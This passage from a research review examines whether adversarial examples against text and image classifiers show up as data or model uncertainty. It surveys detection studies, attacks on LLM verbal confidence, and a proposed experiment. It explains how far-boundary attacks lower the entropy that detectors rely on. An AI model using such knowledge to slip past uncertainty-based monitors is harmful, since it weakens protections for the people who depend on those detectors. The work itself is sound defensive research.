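Smith and Gal tested this on handwritten digits by blending pairs of images in two ways. The first averages the images pixel by pixel, which gives two faint digits overlaid. The second uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Averaging the lists for two images and rebuilding gives a single digit with a shape between the two. Smith and Gal assume that these rebuilt digits stay on the manifold, while the overlaid digits leave it.

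They then moved step by step from one digit to the other and measured the uncertainty of a classifier with dropout. Predictive entropy rose wherever the class was ambiguous, in both types of blend. Mutual information stayed roughly constant along the rebuilt digits but peaked clearly among the double exposures. The pattern held at the halfway point between 3,000 randomly chosen digits of different classes, where only mutual information distinguished the two types of blend.

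This clearly shows that the two kinds of uncertainty can differ in the way the objection requires. But a double exposure isn't an adversarial image, because nobody searched for a blend that would fool the classifier, and people would not agree on its label.

### Cats and dogs

For a more realistic test, Smith and Gal took a ResNet image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and fine-tuned it to tell cats from dogs. They put dropout only in the new part at the end of the network and ran each photo through it 20 times. They altered the photos with three attacks. The fast gradient method (FGM) changes all the pixels in one step, the basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps, and the momentum iterative method (MIM) is a stronger variant of BIM. "Strength" in the table is the limit on how much any pixel may change. The benign images were unaltered photos and photos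 with random noise added.

| Attack | Strength | Labels changed | AUC, predictive entropy | AUC, mutual information | The same, failed attacks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 5 | 90.0% | 0.071 | 0.728 | 0.733 |
| FGM | 5 | 56.3% | 0.426 | 0.557 | 0.497 |
| MIM | 5 | 91.7% | 0.048 | 0.657 | 0.669 |
| BIM | 10 | 91.7% | 0.069 | 0.708 | 0.723 |
| FGM | 10 | 54.7% | 0.480 | 0.529 | 0.491 |
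| MIM | 10 | 90.7% | 0.053 | 0.661 | 0.665 |

An AUC of 0.071 means that a random adversarial photo had lower entropy than a random benign one about 93% of the time, so the model was surer of the altered photos than of the real ones. Smith and Gal infer that the model finds many of the ordinary photos ambiguous. The attacks also lower the AUC, because once the label has flipped, raising the wrong label's probability reduces the entropy. A detector that flagged unusually low entropy would have had an AUC of 0.93 against BIM, compared with 0.73 for mutual information, but it would fail against attacks that stop at the decision boundary.

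Smith and Gal do not report expected entropy, the usual estimate of data uncertainty, but an upper limit on its AUC follows from their figures. Against BIM at strength 5, predictive entropy is lower for the adversarial photo in 92.9% of random pairs, and mutual information is higher in 72.8%, so both are true in at least 65.7% of pairs. Expected entropy is predictive entropy minus mutual information, so it is lower for the adversarial photo in all those pairs, and its AUC is at most 0.34. For MIM at the same strength, the limit is 0.39.

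The estimate of data uncertainty thus tended to fall under these attacks, while the estimate of model uncertainty rose. If Wang and colleagues expected data uncertainty to rise with anomaly, this result is evidence against that expectation, although it may reflect how these attacks push the model toward confident predictions more than it reflects anomalous images in general.

The FGM results support the objection much less. Smith and Gal suspect that the poor detection is related to FGM's low success rate. If failed attacks explained the low AUC of mutual information, a measure of model uncertainty, removing them should have raised it. At strength 5, it instead fell from 0.557 to 0.497, so mutual information detected successful single-step attacks no better than chance.

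### Why variance works almost as well

Many detectors, including ADDMU, use the variance of the label probabilities across dropout runs instead. Smith and Gal explain why it behaves like mutual information. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability of label $j$ in run $i$, and $\bar p_j$ its average over $T$ runs. Then the estimate of mutual information is

$$\hat I = \sum_j \Big( \frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_{ij}\ln p_{ij} - \bar p_j \ln \bar p_j \Big).$$

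The first term in the series for the logarithm is $\ln p \approx p - 1$. Putting this in makes the linear parts cancel, which leaves

$$\hat I \approx \sum_j \Big( \frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_{ij}^2 - \bar p_j^2 \Big).$$

The expression in brackets is the variance of label $j$'s probability, so the summed variance is the leading term of the mutual information.

The approximation is good for uncertain predictions and poor for confident ones. If two runs assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to one of two labels, the summed variance is 0.020 and the mutual information is 0.020 nats. If they assign 0.99 and 0.91, the mutual information is still about 0.019 nats, but the summed variance is only 0.003. Variance therefore gives less weight to disagreement when the average prediction is confident, as it is for a far-boundary example.

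### Confident where it should not be

Smith and Gal also mapped the classifier's uncertainty. They compressed each digit image to two numbers, so that every point on a plane could be decoded into an image, and shaded the plane by mutual information. Mutual information was low among the real digits, even at the borders between classes, where predictive entropy was high. It mostly rose away from the digits, but the map had holes where the decoded images were nonsense and the network was still confident. For example, the network classified one shapeless image as a 2. Smith and Gal suggest that attacks on dropout networks succeed by finding such holes. Pooling the predictions of a few separately trained dropout networks closed some of the holes, though Smith and Gal judged this by eye.

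Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, and better sampling would not change that. With two labels, an average prediction of 90% allows at most 0.325 nats of mutual information, one of 99% allows 0.056, and one of 99.9% allows 0.008. An attack that raises the model's confidence therefore lowers this limit, whether or not the attacker is trying to avoid detection.

*Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2021) shows the effect by attacking one image with increasing strength. Its estimates of model uncertainty and data uncertainty, which use variances instead of entropies, both peaked at about the strength where the label flipped, then fell as the network's confidence in the wrong label rose. Across a test set of digits, raising the strength of BIM from 0.12 to 0.30 (on a different scale from Smith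 and Gal's) lowered the AUC of the model-uncertainty estimate from 0.93 to 0.60, and that of the data-uncertainty estimate from 0.95 to 0.64.

The similarity of those two falls weakens the objection. Tuna and colleagues ran 30 such comparisons, with five attacks at two strengths on three image datasets. The AUCs of the two estimates never differed by more than 0.09. The model-uncertainty estimate did better in 16 comparisons and the data-uncertainty estimate in 13. If adversarial images raised only model uncertainty, the AUC of the data-uncertainty estimate should have been close to 0.5.

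The contrast with the cats and dogs probably comes from the benign images. The digit classifier was 99.1% accurate and presumably had very low uncertainty on most ordinary digits, so an adversarial digit near the decision boundary stood out. The cat-and-dog network often had high uncertainty on ordinary photos, so its predictions on adversarial photos looked confident by comparison. The AUC of any uncertainty score depends on how uncertain the model is about benign inputs, which varies with the task.

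Tuna and colleagues add a score that has no such ceiling. It measures how well an image's features in the network's last hidden layer fit the predicted class. Its AUC against BIM on digits rose from 0.77 to 0.98 as the attack got stronger. However, they trained the score on images altered by BIM, which may explain part of that success.

### Distance as model uncertainty in text

Studies of text often estimate model uncertainty by measuring a sentence's distance from the training data, a method that needs only one model. Vazhentsev and colleagues use Mahalanobis distance, the robust density estimate of Yoo and colleagues, and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty. The last adds up the densities of all the classes, weighted by how common each class is.

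If model uncertainty is measured as distance from the training data, then anomaly is model uncertainty by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The claim is informative only if distance also behaves as model uncertainty should, predicting errors caused by unfamiliar text but not errors caused by ambiguity.

Results on two of Vazhentsev and colleagues' datasets fit well with the view that anomaly is model uncertainty. They built one test set from tweets on which annotators had disagreed about hateful or offensive language, so it should be rich in data uncertainty. They ranked the tweets by a probability-based score and by robust density, then added up the errors that remained as they discarded the most uncertain tweets, so a lower total is better. With the classifier ELECTRA, the total was 887 for the probability-based score and 1,066 for robust density. On ParaDetox, another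 toxicity dataset, robust density did far better, with a total of 9.0 against 27.2. The pattern was the same on both datasets with BERT.

Their hybrid score has to mix distances and probabilities, which have different scales, so it first replaces each with its rank among a set of reference texts. For a text far from the training data, the mixture is

$$(1-\alpha)\,R_E + \alpha\,R_A,$$

where $R_E$ is the rank by distance, $R_A$ is the rank by the probability-based score and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a text that ranks 900th of 1,000 by distance and 300th by the probability-based score gets 600. On ToxiGen, a set of subtly hateful sentences, validation data favoured exactly this weight. The hybrid total was about 10% lower than that of either score alone.

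The results fit the theory less well when the test texts differ from the training texts. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that the hybrid then did little better than its two parts, and they suggest that most errors came from out-of-distribution text, which distance handles well. Their own figures for Amazon product reviews contradict this. A simple classifier could tell the training reviews from the test reviews fairly well, so the data had shifted, but Mahalanobis distance was still a much worse guide to errors than the probability-based score, with totals of 4,693 and 3,529 respectively for ELECTRA.

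Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, tested disagreement as well as density on text. They trained classifiers on English voice commands, Danish news and Finnish sentences, then checked whether uncertainty was higher on commands outside the system's scope, on Danish tweets, and on Finnish hospital records, forum posts, tweets and poetry. In theory, mutual information should be the best signal of such unfamiliar text. It was the best in only one of 21 combinations of model and language, although some of the models give a single prediction, so mutual information can't be computed for them. One version of BERT also had a density score, but in all three languages its highest label probability separated familiar from unfamiliar text better than that score did.

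Ulmer and colleagues plotted uncertainty word by word through individual sentences. Mutual information was generally low, so most of the total counted as data uncertainty. They took this as a sign that data uncertainty dominates in language. It could equally mean that dropout and small ensembles miss much of the model uncertainty, as we would expect from the holes in Smith and Gal's map.

They also found that with more training data, a model's uncertainty could track its errors less well. On Danish tweets, BERT's uncertainty tracked its errors best when it had trained on the fewest news sentences. None of these texts came from an attack, so the study bears on anomaly in general and only indirectly on adversarial sentences.

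### Whether the two kinds can be separated

Several papers since 2024 question whether anyone can measure data uncertainty and model uncertainty separately. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), which reports the largest set of measurements, applies the usual split into expected entropy and mutual information to 12 methods on ImageNet. The two estimates ranked the images in almost the same order, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99.

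Some correlation between data uncertainty and model uncertainty is legitimate, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet and therefore less familiar to the models. Mucsányi and colleagues compared disagreement among human annotators with the models' estimated model uncertainty, and concluded that this unavoidable correlation is at most 0.45. That limit may be too low, because noise in either measure would lower the observed correlation.

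de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reply that a correlation between estimates is no proof of failure. If the true uncertainties rise together in a dataset, accurate estimates must do so too. The reply matters for text attacks, because a clumsy edit could make a sentence both unfamiliar and unclear, and correlated estimates would then be correct.

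Their alternative is to change one kind of uncertainty at a time. Training on less data should raise only model uncertainty, and shuffling some of the training labels should raise only data uncertainty. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, mutual information was a sound estimate of model uncertainty. It followed the amount of data closely, and its correlation with the effect of label noise was only 0.015. Expected entropy, the estimate of data uncertainty, followed the label noise almost perfectly, but it also reflected model uncertainty, since its correlation with the effect of the amount of data was 0.947.

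The result for fine-tuned models matters more for text, because most victim models in this literature are fine-tuned versions of BERT or its relatives. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a pretrained image network on CIFAR-10. Mutual information was tiny, and each estimate had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the change it should have ignored. All three copies started from the same pretrained weights, which limited how much their predictions could differ. The same is true of fine-tuned copies of BERT, and Smith and Gal's cat-and-dog network was also fine-tuned.

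The split also limits how high mutual information can be for an ambiguous sentence, a point that de Jong and colleagues credit to earlier work. With two labels, total uncertainty cannot exceed 0.693 nats. If expected entropy is already 0.65, mutual information can be at most 0.043, even if the sentence is also very unfamiliar.

A more basic difficulty is that the boundary between data uncertainty and model uncertainty depends on what one holds fixed, such as the features available to the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, the textbook case of data uncertainty until somebody measures the coin's exact motion and can predict how it will land. *JUCAL* (2026) likewise notes that measuring additional features can reduce data uncertainty. The review "Not what I expected" is ambiguous to a classifier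 given only the words, but probably not to one also given the reviewer's star rating.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that two standard accounts of model uncertainty contradict each other. One defines it as the part that more training data would remove, and the other measures it by mutual information. An example adapted to film reviews shows the conflict. Suppose "sick" is equally likely to be praise or criticism on a certain forum, every reviewer there uses it the same way, and the training reviews all come from elsewhere and give no clue to the forum's usage. The uncertainty about "This film is sick" is $\ln 2$ nats, and all of it is mutual information, because anyone who knew the forum's usage would be certain. Yet more reviews from the old sources would never reduce it, while one labelled forum review that uses "sick" would remove it.

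The conflict also arises when separation is incomplete. If one training review in 10,000 came from the forum, a training set of 5,000 would still have a 61% chance of containing no forum reviews, so on average 61% of the uncertainty would remain.

This matters for adversarial sentences because they are rare or absent in benign training text. If data uncertainty is whatever uncertainty would remain after training on unlimited benign text, uncertainty about an unfamiliar kind of edit could count as data uncertainty, and Wang and colleagues would be right, though for a reason they do not give. If the training data may also include altered sentences, the same uncertainty counts as model uncertainty and the objection is right. Young proposes three categories instead of two, separating uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce from uncertainty that only data from a different source can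 reduce. Uncertainty about anomalous sentences would often be of the latter kind.

Young also proves that disagreement within an ensemble can reflect the training procedure rather than what the models have yet to learn. In one idealised setting, training leads every member to the same prediction, so disagreement shrinks to zero even though real uncertainty remains. In another, the disagreement is left over from the random starting weights, so doubling their scale would quadruple the variance. These proofs cover special cases and don't show how far off a BERT ensemble would be, but they mean that low mutual information on an adversarial sentence is poor evidence that the model has nothing to learn about it.

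Expected entropy is also an unreliable measure of data uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) points out that it only estimates the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, and that the estimate can be far off when data are limited. The paper therefore rejects as misleading Kendall and Gal's statement that data uncertainty doesn't increase for inputs far from the training data. The standard objection rests partly on that statement.

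An experiment by Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, shows how badly the names can mislead. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and mixed photos of house numbers into the test images. Mutual information was not systematically higher for the house numbers. When they discarded the most uncertain images first, ranking them by expected entropy left fewer errors than ranking them by mutual information. If the names are taken literally, the house numbers had data uncertainty, but a clear photo of a house number isn't ambiguous, and none of the ten labels is correct for it.

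Aldomà and colleagues conclude that anomaly is neither kind. Both kinds describe doubt about the label $y$ once the input $x$ is given, and neither covers whether $x$ belongs to the domain of the training data $\mathcal{D}$ at all. They call this third kind domain uncertainty and combine it with the others in a joint probability:

$$p(x, y \mid \mathcal{D}) = p(x \mid \mathcal{D})\; p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}).$$

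In their test, multiplying the classifier's confidence by the true value of $p(x \mid \mathcal{D})$ gave much better results than any uncertainty score. They acknowledge that nobody has that true value in practice, and models that estimate it sometimes assign higher probability to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Perplexity had the same problem with the planted financial documents.

The objection is still persuasive conceptually, since unfamiliarity and ambiguity are different properties of a sentence. It is much weaker as a claim about measurements, because mutual information can stay low on strange inputs and expected entropy can rise on clear ones. Wang and colleagues' suggestion has the same weakness, because even if expected entropy rose with the degree of anomaly, the rise could come from model uncertainty and would not establish a link to data uncertainty.

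A fair test would need measures that do not come from splitting one model's entropy. Mucsányi and colleagues compared two such measures on ordinary ImageNet photos, using Mahalanobis distance for unfamiliarity and human disagreement for ambiguity. Distance was uncorrelated with disagreement, while almost all the other scores they tested had rank correlations with disagreement of 0.37 to 0.46. This result favours the objection, at least for photos without adversarial changes.

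## Whether anomaly and data uncertainty rise together

Anomaly and data uncertainty can rise together only if both take intermediate values, and the degree of anomaly rarely does. When Wang and colleagues plotted the scores of 500 adversarial and 500 benign texts, essentially all of them fell below 0.1 or above 0.9.

The score therefore works almost like a yes-or-no answer. Suppose we treat it as exactly 0 or 1, with equally many texts in each group. Its correlation with any measure of uncertainty is then

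$$r = \frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2 + 4s^2}},$$

where $D$ is the difference between the average uncertainty of flagged and unflagged texts, and $s$ is the standard deviation within each group. If flagged texts average 0.4 nats, unflagged ones average 0.2 and $s$ is 0.2, the correlation is about 0.45. That looks respectable, but it reflects only the gap between two averages. It would be the same if the strangest of the flagged texts were the least ambiguous.

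Converting the scores to odds spreads them out again. The "any best" sentence, at 97.6%, has odds of 41 to 1 of being adversarial. Another altered review, "Thereby powerfully cheery that pollyana would reach for a barf bag", scores 92.9%, or 13 to 1. But these odds are only as accurate as the probabilities behind them, which are probably too extreme. A well-calibrated detector whose scores all lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1 would misclassify at most 10% of texts. The general detector misclassified more than 10% in 13 of its 26 tests. Its error rate was highest, at about 16%, in the test that mixed unaltered IMDB reviews with ones that Alzantot had altered.

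Perplexity and density do vary by degrees, so they are better candidates for a correlation.

### Where the search stops

Even with a graded score, the sign of the correlation can depend on when the attack stops searching. An ordinary attack usually stops just past the decision boundary, where the victim model's entropy is high, while a search for examples far from the boundary ends where entropy is low.

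Yin and colleagues give the victim model's confidence at both points for three texts. They don't give entropies, but the confidence sets limits on them. The table's entropies are in nats and assume at most four possible labels, the largest number in any of their datasets.

| Text | Confidence before the attack | At the flip | After a longer search | Entropy at the flip | Entropy after a longer search |
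|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the Steelers | 100% | 57% | 95% | at least 0.68 | at most 0.25 |
| Cisco's research centre in Tokyo | 71% | 63% | 95% | at least 0.66 | at most 0.25 |
| A video game awards show | 93% | 57% | 90% | at least 0.68 | at most 0.43 |

In the awards show item, the ordinary attack changed only "Video" to "tv", and the longer search changed only "Game" to "play". The two versions look about equally odd, but their entropies differ greatly. The Cisco item had an entropy of at least 0.60 before the attack, so the longer search left the model less uncertain about the altered text than about the original.

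A study that used only ordinary attacks would probably find that adversarial sentences have higher entropy than benign ones. If the attacks continued far enough, it would find that the adversarial sentences have lower entropy, as Smith and Gal did with photos of cats and dogs.

Readers would hardly notice the difference between text from ordinary attacks and text from longer searches. On Yelp reviews, people rated how well the meaning was preserved at 4.11 out of 5 after ordinary attacks and 4.08 after longer searches, and an automatic checker found only slightly more grammatical errors after the longer searches. If data uncertainty is a property of the text, it should have changed very little.

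Expected entropy has the same problem, because it can't exceed predictive entropy. If an attack makes the averaged prediction 95% confident in one of two labels, expected entropy is at most 0.20 nats, however ambiguous readers find the sentence. Stopping the attack as soon as the label flips removes that limit, but expected entropy may still be low, because most of the predictive entropy may come from disagreement between models.

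The stopping rule can also move uncertainty from one category to the other. Suppose an attack searches against one of five models, while the other four remain 95% confident in the right label. With two labels, the uncertainty splits as follows (in nats):

| The attacked model's confidence in the wrong label | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
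| 95% | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The longer search lowers the estimate of data uncertainty and more than doubles the estimate of model uncertainty, even if the two sentences are equally clear. This may partly explain why ADDMU's masking-based score lost more of its accuracy on far-boundary examples than dropout variance did, although neither score exactly matches a quantity in the table.

Wang and colleagues describe an adversarial example as lying just on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so they expected a random change to push many such texts back. Translating altered SST-2 sentences into another language and back raised BERT's accuracy on them from 36.2% to 76.6% for TextFooler and from 11.8% to 54.1% for BertAttack. The altered sentences had been close to the model's decision boundary, but many still contained evidence for the right label.

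ADDMU's two scores, masking-based uncertainty and dropout variance, don't always rise together either. When Yin and colleagues mapped texts by both scores, benign texts clustered where both were low, and adversarial ones tended to be high on at least one. For the Pruthi typo attack on SNLI, the adversarial texts spread mainly towards high dropout variance. This fits the view that a typo is unfamiliar to the model without being ambiguous, but the evidence is weak because masking-based uncertainty worked poorly on SNLI in general.

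### What readers make of altered sentences

Where the search stops affects human judgments only through the words it changes. The suggested link between anomaly and data uncertainty is also in tension with Wang and colleagues' own definition, which says people should still label an adversarial example correctly. If an attack fully meets that standard, readers will agree on the label, and data uncertainty will be low however strange the sentence is. A positive relation could come only from attacks that damage the meaning or from sentences that were already ambiguous.

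Their examples include both kinds of result. The "powerfully cheery" review is odd, but the mention of a barf bag leaves little doubt that the critic disliked the film. BertAttack's version of the review about comedy and romance is much worse. It describes the film's "straight hybrid of satire and - defaulted", which may or may not be praise, so readers could easily disagree about the critic's opinion.

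The relabelling experiment by Yin and colleagues comes closest to measuring whether anomaly and data uncertainty rise together. Three crowd workers labelled each altered review positive or negative. For TextFooler on SST-2, the label had changed in 13% of the reviews that ADDMU detected and 36% of those it missed.

A changed label isn't the same as disagreement, though. When "a bright sheen" becomes "a bad sheen", every reader may switch from positive to negative. The label has changed, but the new sentence is as clear as the old one. Suppose that 36% of all individual votes go against the original labels. This could happen in two very different ways:

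| How the votes fall | Votes against the original label | Average entropy of readers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| All readers switch on 36% of reviews and none switch on the rest | 36% | 0 |
| On every review, 36% of readers switch | 36% | 0.65 nats |

The first case has no data uncertainty, and the second has nearly the maximum. Readers can't distinguish between them using the published percentages.

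The percentages may still set an upper limit on average entropy. For a given share of votes against the original labels, average entropy is highest when that share is the same for every review. If the percentages count individual votes, average entropy can be at most 0.38 nats for the TextFooler reviews from SST-2 that ADDMU detected and 0.65 nats for those it missed, so there is less room for ambiguity among the detected reviews. If the percentages instead come from majority votes, this limit doesn't hold, because a review whose original label won two to one would count as unchanged.

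The experiment has other limitations as a test of ambiguity. The workers labelled only attacked reviews, so we don't know how often they would have rejected the original labels of unaltered reviews. They had to choose between positive and negative, so anyone who couldn't understand a review had to guess. Three workers per review are also too few to measure disagreement reliably.

Other human studies suggest that oddness and ambiguity often occur separately. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, people suspected a computer of altering about 60% of the adversarial texts, but judges in Jin and colleagues' study of TextFooler mostly gave altered texts the right labels. Together, the studies make it plausible that many altered sentences are odd but clear. They do not show how common such sentences are, because they used different texts and asked different questions.

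On balance, the human evidence counts against a strong general link. A weaker link is still possible, in which clumsy edits sometimes make a sentence both strange and unclear.

### Confidence in large language models

A large language model can state its confidence in words, which gives another way to look for the link. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, asked models for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100%. They mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with some checks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, all of which are now old models.

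Stated confidence fell by at most 5% on adversarial versions of SST-2 sentences, although accuracy also fell. If the sentences were still clear, ambiguity would justify only a small drop in confidence. But the models were making more mistakes, so their confidence should have dropped further for reasons other than ambiguity.

Obadinma and Zhu got a clearer result by deleting the words of each question one by one, in order of importance, and recording the answer and confidence as they went. A question with most of its words missing often can't have a clear answer, so data uncertainty must rise at some point. Yet average confidence rose and fell inconsistently, and stayed within 15% of its original level even when most of the question was gone. The answers changed increasingly often as more words disappeared.

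Stated confidence is therefore a poor measure of data uncertainty, at least for these models. Changes in the answers track the damage better, which supports methods that compare answers across versions of a question.

How the researchers prompted the model affected its confidence much more than most edits did. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, Llama-3-8B's average confidence was 43.2% when it answered directly and 92.4% when it reasoned first. The questions were the same in both cases, so any ambiguity in them was too.

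Obadinma and Zhu also ran attacks that searched for small changes that would lower the model's stated confidence. Successful attacks typically lowered it by about 20 points and often changed the answer too. This doesn't show that the altered questions were more ambiguous, since the search selected edits that lowered confidence. As with the stopping-rule problem in classifiers, the attacker's goal partly determines the uncertainty that researchers later measure. The attacks also widened the gap between stated confidence and the probabilities that the model gave to its words, so a study's results could depend on which of the two it used.

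Another experiment suggests that a model can detect a disturbance and still understand the text. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, disturbed eight models' internal activations for one sentence and asked the models whether anything had happened. The disturbances were weak enough that the models still answered simple comprehension questions with at least 95% accuracy. Without a disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. With the strongest disturbances, most models answered "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 95.9% for Gaussian noise.

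Most models answered "yes" more often as the disturbance grew, so their answers provided the kind of gradation that the degree of anomaly lacks. The lower likelihood of the disturbed sentences didn't explain most models' ability to locate them. However, Fornasiere and colleagues changed activations rather than words, so this is only an analogy for adversarial text. Accuracy on easy questions is also a rough substitute for certainty about a harder one.

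### A common root for fragility and hallucination

A more ambitious claim connects adversarial examples with hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things fluently. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, argue that both come from a single trade-off, which they express as an inequality borrowed from quantum mechanics:

$$\Delta m \, \Delta p \geq \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

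$\Delta p$ measures how much the sensitivity of the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) to small input changes varies between inputs. $\Delta m$ measures how widely the inputs themselves are spread, after removing the part of the spread that correlates with sensitivity. Both give more weight to inputs with a high loss. On this account, training an image classifier to draw sharp distinctions makes $\Delta m$ small and forces $\Delta p$ up, so small changes can flip its predictions. Hallucination is at the other extreme, where the prompt doesn't narrow down the possible continuations enough.

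The "uncertainty" in this inequality is a spread of inputs and gradients, not uncertainty about the right label, so the principle wouldn't establish a link to data uncertainty even if it were correct. The inequality also follows mathematically for practically any smooth loss, so the case for a common cause has to rest on the experiments.

Those experiments use the strength of alignment between an input $x$ and the gradient of its loss:

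$$c(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}|}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L} \rVert}.$$

Zhang and colleagues found that, in image classifiers, $c$ stayed higher for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. Small changes that raised the loss usually also raised $c$. They then trained classifiers with the pixels that contributed most to $c$ partly masked. One network's accuracy rose from 0.01% to 77.55% under a standard attack, but only from 0.10% to 1.28% under an attack with a different objective. An additional training penalty improved the second result considerably, but the large difference between attacks suggests that $c$ captures only part of the weakness.

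In the language-model experiment, a model answered 500 maths problems, and a panel of other models judged whether its answers contained claims that were confident but unsupported or wrong. Four scores were calculated from the prompt alone, before the model wrote an answer. The table shows how well each score predicted a hallucination, using only the answers on which the judges all agreed.

| Score, with high values meaning more risk | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
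|---|---|---|
| Low alignment $c$ | 0.694 | 0.58–0.79 |
| Small gap between the model's top choices for the next word | 0.685 | 0.57–0.79 |
| High entropy of the next-word predictions | 0.532 | 0.44–0.63 |
| High loss on the prompt's own words | 0.351 | 0.25–0.46 |

The new measure did no better than the simple gap between top choices, given the width of the intervals. Entropy was close to chance. The last row is the most relevant to anomaly, because loss on the prompt's words is the logarithm of perplexity. Its AUC of 0.351 means hallucinations tended to follow the less anomalous prompts. However, these were unaltered maths problems, and a wrong answer to a clear problem isn't a sign of data uncertainty.

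None of the experiments tested adversarial attacks on text. The alignment measure also uses the error on the true label for images, but the difficulty of predicting the prompt itself for language models. Even if the theory is correct, it places adversarial fragility and hallucination at opposite ends of a scale, so it gives little reason to expect that more anomalous sentences will be more ambiguous.

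### A test that would decide the matter

A decisive test would start with about 200 sentences, some clear and some ambiguous, and collect labels for each from 50 readers. With that many readers, the entropy of the labels underestimates the true value by only about 0.01 nats when opinion is evenly divided. No reader would label two versions of the same sentence, because the clearer version could give away the meaning of the other.

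Researchers would then create two series of four altered versions of each sentence, with one, two, four and eight edits. One series would contain typos that readers can easily undo, and the other would remove words that indicate the label or make them vaguer. With the original, that makes nine versions of each sentence.

The anomaly measure should be trained only on benign text. Perplexity would detect unusual wording, and a density score would detect unusual features. The density score should use features from a model that the attack never queried. Otherwise, text could again score as more anomalous because it is close to the attacked model's decision boundary.

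Holding the distance to the boundary fixed is difficult. With two labels, comparing only sentences whose averaged predictions have the same confidence also fixes the predictive entropy, which is the sum of mutual information and expected entropy. Any rise in mutual information would then force an equal fall in expected entropy, so the two measures could never rise together.

A better approach is to keep the attacked model's confidence roughly constant and measure uncertainty with other models. At every step in both series, the attack could search until the attacked model gave the wrong label with 70% to 80% confidence. Expected entropy and mutual information would be calculated from an ensemble of separately trained models that played no part in the search. Ideally, these models would also have different pretraining, because copies fine-tuned from the same weights may differ too little.

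The analysis should compare altered versions of the same sentence with one another:

$$U_{si} = a_s + \beta A_{si} + \text{error},$$

where $A_{si}$ is the anomaly of version $i$ of sentence $s$, $U_{si}$ is one of the three measures of uncertainty, and $a_s$ is a separate starting level for each sentence. The slope $\beta$ shows how uncertainty changes as a sentence becomes stranger. The starting levels prevent a few naturally ambiguous sentences from creating a correlation. The originals would stay out of this calculation, because the attacked model usually labels them correctly, but their labels would show how ambiguous each sentence was at the start.

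The main positions predict different patterns as anomaly rises:

| Position | Disagreement among readers | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly appears as data uncertainty | rises | rises | little change |
| Anomaly is model uncertainty | little change | little change | rises |
| Altered sentences become both unclear and unfamiliar | rises | rises | rises |
| Closeness to the boundary explains the earlier results | little change | little change | little change |

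If expected entropy rose while readers continued to agree, the result would indicate a flaw in the measure and would not support Wang and colleagues' suggestion. Disagreement could even fall as anomaly rose, because an odd word sometimes removes an ambiguity, as "gyroscope" does in the sentence about the man, the woman and the telescope.

The comparison between the two series matters most. If disagreement rose in both at similar levels of anomaly, anomaly itself would be linked to data uncertainty. If disagreement rose only when the edits damaged important words, the loss of evidence would be causing it, and anomaly would only accompany that loss in some attacks.

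As a further check, researchers could add labelled altered sentences to the training data, retrain the model, and measure its uncertainty again on new altered sentences. Any uncertainty that disappeared was reducible, so it counts as model uncertainty if altered sentences are allowed as training data. Yin and colleagues found that adding far-boundary examples lowered the success rate of the far-boundary attack from about 89% to 77%, so models can learn something from such sentences. They didn't report how this affected the models' uncertainty.

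The full design needs 90,000 human labels. At the five cents per task that Yin and colleagues paid, they would cost $4,500.
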